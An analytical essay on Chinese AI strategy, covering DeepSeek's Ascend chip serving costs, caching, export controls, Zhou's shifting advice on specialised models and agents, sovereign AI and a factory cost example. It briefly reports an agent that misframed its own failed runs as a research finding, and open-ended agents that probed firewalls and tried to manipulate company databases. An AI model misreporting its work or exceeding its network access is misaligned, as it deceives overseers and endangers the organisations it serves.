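Zhou said that some of the Ascend card's performance measures were only 30 to 40 per cent of the rival's. DeepSeek's documentation for its attention software, which handles how a model relates each token to the others, supports this. 赵 found that it lists 425 trillion operations a second for the Ascend 950 when reading input, which is 31 per cent of the B200's 1,350 trillion. When writing output, the Ascend reaches 36 per cent of the B200's figure.

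Better software is unlikely to close much of that gap. After an update in late November, DeepSeek's software was using 98.5 per cent of the Ascend chip's available computing power during the reading stage and 86.1 per cent during the writing stage, so there is little left to gain in reading.

Zhou also credited Chinese engineers with raising each card's effective throughput to more than 35 times what it could compute directly. This figure comes from caching. An agent working through a long task resends its whole history to the model at every step, with a little new text at the end. DeepSeek's servers store the intermediate results for the old text and reuse them. In those two hours, 97.2 per cent of the input was text they had already processed.

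With a cache hit rate of 97.2%, the chips had to process only 28 of every 1,000 input tokens, which multiplies throughput by 1 / (1 − 0.972), or about 35.7. The hit rate alone is enough to explain the multiple, whatever chip does the remaining work. With the same cache, the Ascend card's 26,000 tokens a second would become about 930,000 and the rival's 78,000 would become about 2.8 million, so the rival would still be three times as fast.

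Caching probably also explains much of the small difference in delay. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, and the cache would leave about 2,700 of them to process. At the speeds in the table, that would take about 0.11 seconds on one Ascend card and about 0.04 on one rival card. The difference of roughly 70 milliseconds is close to the 72 that DeepSeek measured. Without a cache, the same request would take 3.8 seconds on the Ascend card and 1.3 on the rival card.

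This calculation is crude, because real systems spread requests over several cards and handle many at once. But it suggests that customers would notice the slower chip more if each sent a long document that the servers had not processed before.

Caching increases throughput far more than revenue, because DeepSeek charges 1 yuan per million tokens for new input but only 0.02 yuan for cached input. The technology commentator 大G看科技 (2026) calculates in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* ("DeepSeek opens its inference code for Huawei's Ascend") that a fully loaded Ascend card would earn 93.7 yuan an hour if all its input were new. With the cache, it would handle 35.7 times as much input but earn only 1.7 times as much, or 158.8 yuan an hour. At the 80 per cent load that DeepSeek assumed, it would earn 127 yuan an hour, slightly above the published figure, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

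Zhou acknowledged that the 118 yuan is revenue, not profit. The Ascend card earns 37 per cent as much as the rival, so it is the better investment only if buying, housing and running it costs less than 37 per cent as much. DeepSeek has not published its costs. The 118 yuan may be too low, because DeepSeek applied off-peak prices to two hours that fell in its peak period. Peak prices would raise it to about 236 yuan, but they would presumably double the rival's figure too.

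Other companies cannot get this performance just by downloading the code. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, reports that the release leaves out the cache system and the software that balances work between copies of the model. A company with its own Ascend cards can run the model, but to match DeepSeek's results it would have to build those parts itself and have customers whose requests repeat as much as DeepSeek's do. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) points out that the figures describe DeepSeek's own deployment.

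Zhou's main point still holds. DeepSeek serves many customers on Chinese chips and replies to them quickly. It needs about 2.7 Ascend cards to match the revenue from one rival card, so the remaining question is how many cards Huawei can make and at what price.

### Do export controls work?

Zhou's video supports the common criticism that American export controls push China to build its own substitutes. He called CUDA, the software that ties developers to Nvidia's chips, a moat that took nearly twenty years to build, but said it was not the only way forward for AI. He cited Huawei's place on the Entity List as background and argued that China was combining its advances in chips, models and software into its own AI industry.

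In September DeepSeek released six software components for Huawei's Ascend chips that correspond to tools it had already built for Nvidia's. Huawei moved up the Ascend 950DT's deployment on its cloud service from the fourth quarter to August, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026). Faisal mentions reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips after the latest American restrictions.

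AI is also helping to fix the software that has held Chinese chips back. Engineers write small programs, called kernels or operators, that tell a chip how to carry out each basic step of a model, and tuning them for a new chip can take months. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest built a system that writes and tests these programs automatically. Li Yuxuan, a ModelBest scientist, says this can cut the work to days, according to *美国收紧对华AI芯片限制，中国为何反而打开技术大门？* (Global Times, 2026) ("The US is tightening AI chip restrictions on China, so why is China opening its technology?"), a commentary in the state-run newspaper. The system topped both Huawei's and Nvidia's kernel rankings, so American chips can benefit from it too.

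But the controls still hurt. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", although they consider Huawei's system of chips and software mature. They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. eWeek noted in January that China still lacks its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which chipmakers need for the most advanced chips.

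Access was getting harder in late 2026 even apart from the new rules. The Global Times commentary cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had asked some cloud and data-centre partners to promise in future contracts that at least 51 per cent of their services would go to non-Chinese companies.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had violated export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the allegation by late July, and it was unclear whether it was true, according to the ChinaTechNews commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). The commentary argues that a violation would show how porous the controls are. A violation would also suggest that one of China's best labs still depended on American chips for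 training, which fits Zhou's advice to keep using them for now.

Putting Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List, as Treasury Secretary Bessent has threatened, would go further than the chip rules. Moonshot could then face the same restrictions as 360 and lose whatever chance it had of buying H200s legally. But a listing would also give it another reason to switch to Huawei's chips.

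The two views of the controls partly concern different periods. They can slow Chinese developers now and still leave the United States with less influence once Huawei's chips are good enough. If Shan and Patel are right about DeepSeek, its dependence on Nvidia may last only another year or two. How much the United States gains from the delay depends on how far AI advances in the meantime and whether Huawei can also supply the chips Chinese labs need for training.

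## Specialised models and agents as China's path

A country short of chips needs ways to profit from AI without matching American spending. Zhou's advice has changed twice. In November 2024 he told Chinese companies to build specialised models. In March 2026 he told most of them to build agents on existing models instead. By October 2026 he was again advising companies to train models on their own data, this time as part of what he calls sovereign AI.

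### The argument of November 2024

Zhou told Zheng that general-purpose models had excited him the year before, but that he now realised they could reach only undergraduate level, not a specialist's expertise. Training one took nearly all the public data on the internet, and much of it was of poor quality. Tang Yi, who runs the China arm of the software company Evernote, said in the same article that good data was becoming scarce, which could hurt returns.

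Zhou concluded that only giants such as Alibaba and Baidu needed to follow OpenAI's route. He thought other companies should draw on China's varied industries and long supply chains to build specialised models that customers could run on one or two graphics cards.

Zhou told Ren and Yang that by a specialised model he meant a general model with ten billion parameters or fewer, trained further on an industry's data. A model of that size could plausibly run on one or two graphics cards. At two bytes per parameter, ten billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a top consumer card. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each. A company with a budget for only one or two cards therefore cannot run the best open model.

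Zhou was only half right about giants. Moonshot produced a leading model although it is far smaller than Alibaba. But now that anyone can download K3, other companies have even less reason to train their own general model.

Zhou told Ren and Yang that a general model is stunning at first but, when asked for details, turns out to have no knowledge of a particular business. This is a better reason for specialising than the undergraduate comparison. A factory's maintenance records, for example, are not on the internet, so even a very capable model trained on public text will not have learned them.

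He named six areas in which to apply models:

- everyday tools that let ordinary people benefit from AI
- devices with small models built in, from cars to phones
- traditional industries, where one specialised model would solve one specialised problem
- emerging industries such as self-driving cars, robots and drug development
- scientific research, for example on energy
- security, which all the other uses need

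The list covers so much of the economy that a company could hardly use it to decide where to start. His argument for specialised models fits traditional industries best, because their knowledge is the least public.

### AlphaGo, AlphaFold and AlphaChip

Zhou cited three Google systems as evidence that specialisation works. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaChip arranges the components of a computer chip. Google built each system for a specific task, and none is a language model trained further on an industry's data.

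AlphaGo, AlphaFold and AlphaChip also had training data or feedback that most businesses lack. AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself because a computer can determine the winner. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. AlphaChip could get a score for every layout it tried. A pump factory cannot create a million breakdowns to train a model, and it may take weeks to find out whether a repair worked. AlphaGo was also not cheap to train, because its practice games required far more than one or two graphics cards.

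The three systems are good evidence for specialised AI where data are plentiful and success is easy to measure. They provide little evidence on whether an insurer or a factory should train its own language model.

### Have general models overtaken specialised ones?

The opposing view is that general models improve so fast that specialised training is wasted. Suppose an insurer spends six months collecting claims files and training a model on them. The trained model may well outperform its base model, but by then a newer base model may handle claims even better without special training, because reasoning skill carries over between fields. The insurer would have to train again or fall behind.

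Recent results in physics support part of this view. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five off-the-shelf agents on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring specialities would need considerably longer. One problem, about a turning point in how a black hole gives up information, requires an agent to adapt a paper's five-dimensional equations to four dimensions and solve them numerically. Two of the agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

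OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. Several of its correct answers had looked wrong at first, but the experts checked and found that the errors were in their own solutions.

| Model | Solved, with web search | Cost of the run | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $116 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $240 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $95 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open) | 27 | $37 | $1.39 |
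| GLM 5.3 (open, at list prices) | 21 | $312 | $14.84 |

Zhou's undergraduate premise is out of date, since even DeepSeek's open model solved more than half of a problem set that few undergraduates could begin. Each agent attempted the set only once, so small differences between scores mean little, but the gap between Astra and the open models is far too large to be due to chance.

Costs also matter for Zhou's advice. DeepSeek's model used 27 times as many tokens as Astra and still cost less per solved problem. GLM also has a low list price per token, but it used so many tokens that each solved problem cost six times as much as Astra's. A company should therefore compare models by the cost of a finished task.

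An open model came much closer to the top in *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research. With tools, DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 139 out of 148 across 28 tasks, against 141 for GPT-5.6 Sol. TheoPhysEval used different tasks and tested different models: DeepSeek's Flash model and an OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither set of results compares a general model with one trained specially for physics, so they cannot show which would do better. Physics also suits general models unusually well because researchers publish their work. When Chandra and colleagues switched off web search, Astra still solved 46 problems. They concluded that leading models have memorised large parts of the literature. No model can have memorised a factory's private records, so the results do not refute Zhou's complaint about particular businesses.

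General models are also much weaker at some ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tests them on its staff's tasks, such as designing charts and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the standards Epoch sets for an employee. A human would have had to revise or reject every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set an output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

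The agents did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had already dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A newer round in November tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard.

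Astra could outdo most physicists at a calculation and still set up a simple experiment incorrectly. No single level, such as undergraduate, describes the ability of such a model. Training a small model on industry data would give it knowledge it lacks, but would not obviously improve its judgement. Breaking work into clearly defined steps might help more, and Zhou's later advice is closer to this approach.

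### From specialised models to agents

In May 2025 Zhou recommended both specialised models and agents. He told a Tsinghua University doctoral forum that most organisations outside the top technology companies would concentrate on models for particular industries. He also called agents the main way to put models to use, and expected specialised agents to have ten times the market potential of conventional subscription software, according to Huanqiu.

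He also said that 360's models of 7 to 70 billion parameters kept more than 70 per cent of the ability of models 10 to 100 times their size and could run on an ordinary computer with a graphics card. Huanqiu's report does not mention how 360 measured ability. The hardware claim is believable for the smallest models, but 70 billion parameters take up 35 gigabytes even at half a byte each, which is more memory than a consumer graphics card normally has.

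In the same speech, Zhou said that Chinese open models had cut the cost of a model almost to zero. That gives companies a reason to stop training specialised models, unless they have a strong need for something the nearly free ones don't provide.

By March 2026 he had accepted this. He said that base models were now good enough, that most industries had too little data to justify training their own, and that companies should focus on agents. An agent can look up a maintenance record when it needs one, so the model does not have to learn it in training. This addresses much of his 2024 complaint about general models. The factory can also correct a record without retraining the model.

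In July he told the World AI Conference that AI was moving from the model stage to the agent stage. Jiemian's headline summarised his message as being about a competition over deployment and security.

Zhou does not recommend every kind of agent. In June he distinguished between workflow agents, which follow steps set by people, and open-ended agents, which are given a goal and work out how to reach it. He said that open-ended agents could use tens of times, or even more than a hundred times, as many tokens because they keep trying new approaches. TMTPost quotes him as saying that OpenClaw, an open-ended agent nicknamed "the lobster" in China, could use ten million tokens or more just to check the weather.

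Zhou's objections concerned safety as well as cost. 360 spent half a year trying to make a safe version of OpenClaw and gave up because it could not predict what the agent would do. Zhou said in TMTPost's October interview that such agents had probed firewalls and tried to manipulate databases inside a company network. He advises companies to train staff first, then give them personal AI tools without rushing to connect these to core production systems. He recommends starting work on workflow agents three to six months later.

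That advice is sensible and fits Epoch's finding that models do best on clearly defined tasks. But workflow agents are less flexible than other agents, because somebody has to know the right steps in advance and an unusual case may not fit them.

There is much less evidence that the approach is succeeding in Chinese industry. In 2024 Zhou told Ren and Yang that 360's AI systems for government and industry had done far better than expected, but he gave no figures.

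His own account from June 2026 was less optimistic. He described companies where everyone used AI programming tools and submitted more code, but the organisation was no more efficient. Product managers wrote plans with AI, held the usual meetings and passed the plans to programmers, who used AI within the same job divisions. Zhou compared this to putting an advanced engine on a horse-drawn carriage. He thinks companies have to change their jobs and procedures as well as their tools.

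His example came from software development, one of the easiest kinds of work to hand to AI. A factory would have more to reorganise, including machines and safety procedures. China's large industrial base gives agents plenty of possible uses, but we can't predict from that how many companies will make those changes.

### Can wide use make up for weaker chips?

Zhou also argues that heavy use of AI in the real economy can offset China's weaker chips. This is plausible in one sense, because a country may gain more from a decent model that thousands of factories use every day than from a brilliant one that few companies use. Much of that work does not need the best model available. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which tests models on high-value professional work, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2.

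Wide use could also improve the models. When a technician corrects an agent's diagnosis, the correction becomes an example for later training, and companies with more users collect more examples.

But Chinese labs already use most of their compute to serve customers, as Lin Junyang said in January, and agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Every new factory that signs up leaves less compute for research unless the supply of chips grows. Wide use of AI may therefore help China's economy catch up while making it harder for its labs to do so.

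### Sovereign AI

In October 2026 Zhou brought these ideas together under the name sovereign AI, meaning AI that its user controls. He applies it at five levels: countries, institutions, companies, individuals and families, and devices.

Zhou complains that many companies "rent" their AI, leaving somebody else in control of the model, the chips and the platform. If the supplier raises its prices, the customer has to pay, and if it changes the service, the customer's business may stop. He told 澎湃新闻 that agents make this worse because they build up knowledge of how a company works, and it matters who owns that knowledge.

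He expects sovereign AI to spread in five stages, according to TMTPost:

1. Chinese open models serve countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.
2. American institutions run such models on their own machines.
3. Companies use private data to post-train specialised models.
4. Models enter people's homes.
5. Robots and self-driving cars carry them.

He predicts that companies and homes will eventually use more than half of all tokens internally. The first stage gives a country only limited independence, because the country still relies on Chinese developers for newer models. The second stage looks vulnerable because Washington threatened Chinese developers in July.

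The third stage brings back the specialised model, which Zhou had told most industries in March to forget. The two positions are compatible if agents come first. A company that had too little data in March could let an agent work for a year, record its tasks and the staff's corrections, and then train a model on those records. Post-training also needs far less data than training from scratch.

However, sovereign AI weakens Zhou's argument that wide use can make up for weaker chips, because DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot improve their models with records that other companies keep private.

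360 sells a "sovereign AI operating system" for this market. According to an article on Caijing's website marked as company publicity, the system manages chips, models, a company's knowledge base and its agents. Customers can choose their model and post-train it on their own data. The system limits what agents may do, records their actions and asks a person to approve important ones. 360 says some government and business customers already use it.

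Those controls address real problems, but a customer could end up depending on 360 instead of a model developer. 360 would pass Zhou's own test of who controls the platform only if it let customers easily move their agents and accumulated records to a competitor's system.

### A factory's choice

As an example of these trade-offs, suppose a pump factory wants AI to diagnose 500 machine faults a day. For each fault, a workflow agent reads 20,000 tokens of manuals and repair history and writes a 1,000-token diagnosis. That is 10 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens a day.

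A closed service is the simplest choice. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). At those prices, the factory would pay $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, before any discount for repeated text. Anthropic does not sell to companies in China, so a Chinese factory would have to use a domestic service, probably at a much lower price.

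Alternatively, the factory could run a medium-sized open model on its own server. If the server costs $40,000 and lasts four years, electricity costs $1,000 a year, and part of an engineer's time costs $20,000 a year, the total is $31,000 a year.

Post-training that model would cost more. If technicians spent ten minutes checking each of 5,000 old repair reports at $30 an hour, their time would cost $25,000. The factory would also have to repeat some of the work whenever it moved to a new base model.

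| Option | First-year cost | Control of data | Likely capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service (Fable 5.2) | $36,500 | Repair records go to the supplier | Best on unfamiliar faults |
| Open model with an agent | $31,000 | Records stay in the factory | Good if the manuals and records are good |
| Post-trained open model with an agent | $56,000 plus computing time | Records stay in the factory | Probably best on faults that recur often |

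The small difference between the first two options is misleading, because the factory could also rent an open model. At DeepSeek's price of 1 yuan per million tokens of new input, reading all those manuals and records would cost 3,650 yuan a year, or roughly $500. Running its own server would cost the factory tens of thousands of dollars more. Zhou is right that renting has risks, but at this scale a company that wants control has to spend more than it would on renting.

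The kind of agent may affect cost more than the choice of model. If an open-ended agent used 50 times as many tokens, which is within Zhou's range, the Fable bill would rise to about $1.8 million a year.

The factory could start by testing a rented open model on a few hundred old faults with known causes, after removing anything confidential. If the agent failed because it lacked a manual, the factory could add the manual. Post-training would be worth trying only if the agent had the right documents and kept making the same mistakes. Many factories would never need it, which favours Zhou's advice of March 2026 over his advice of 2024.
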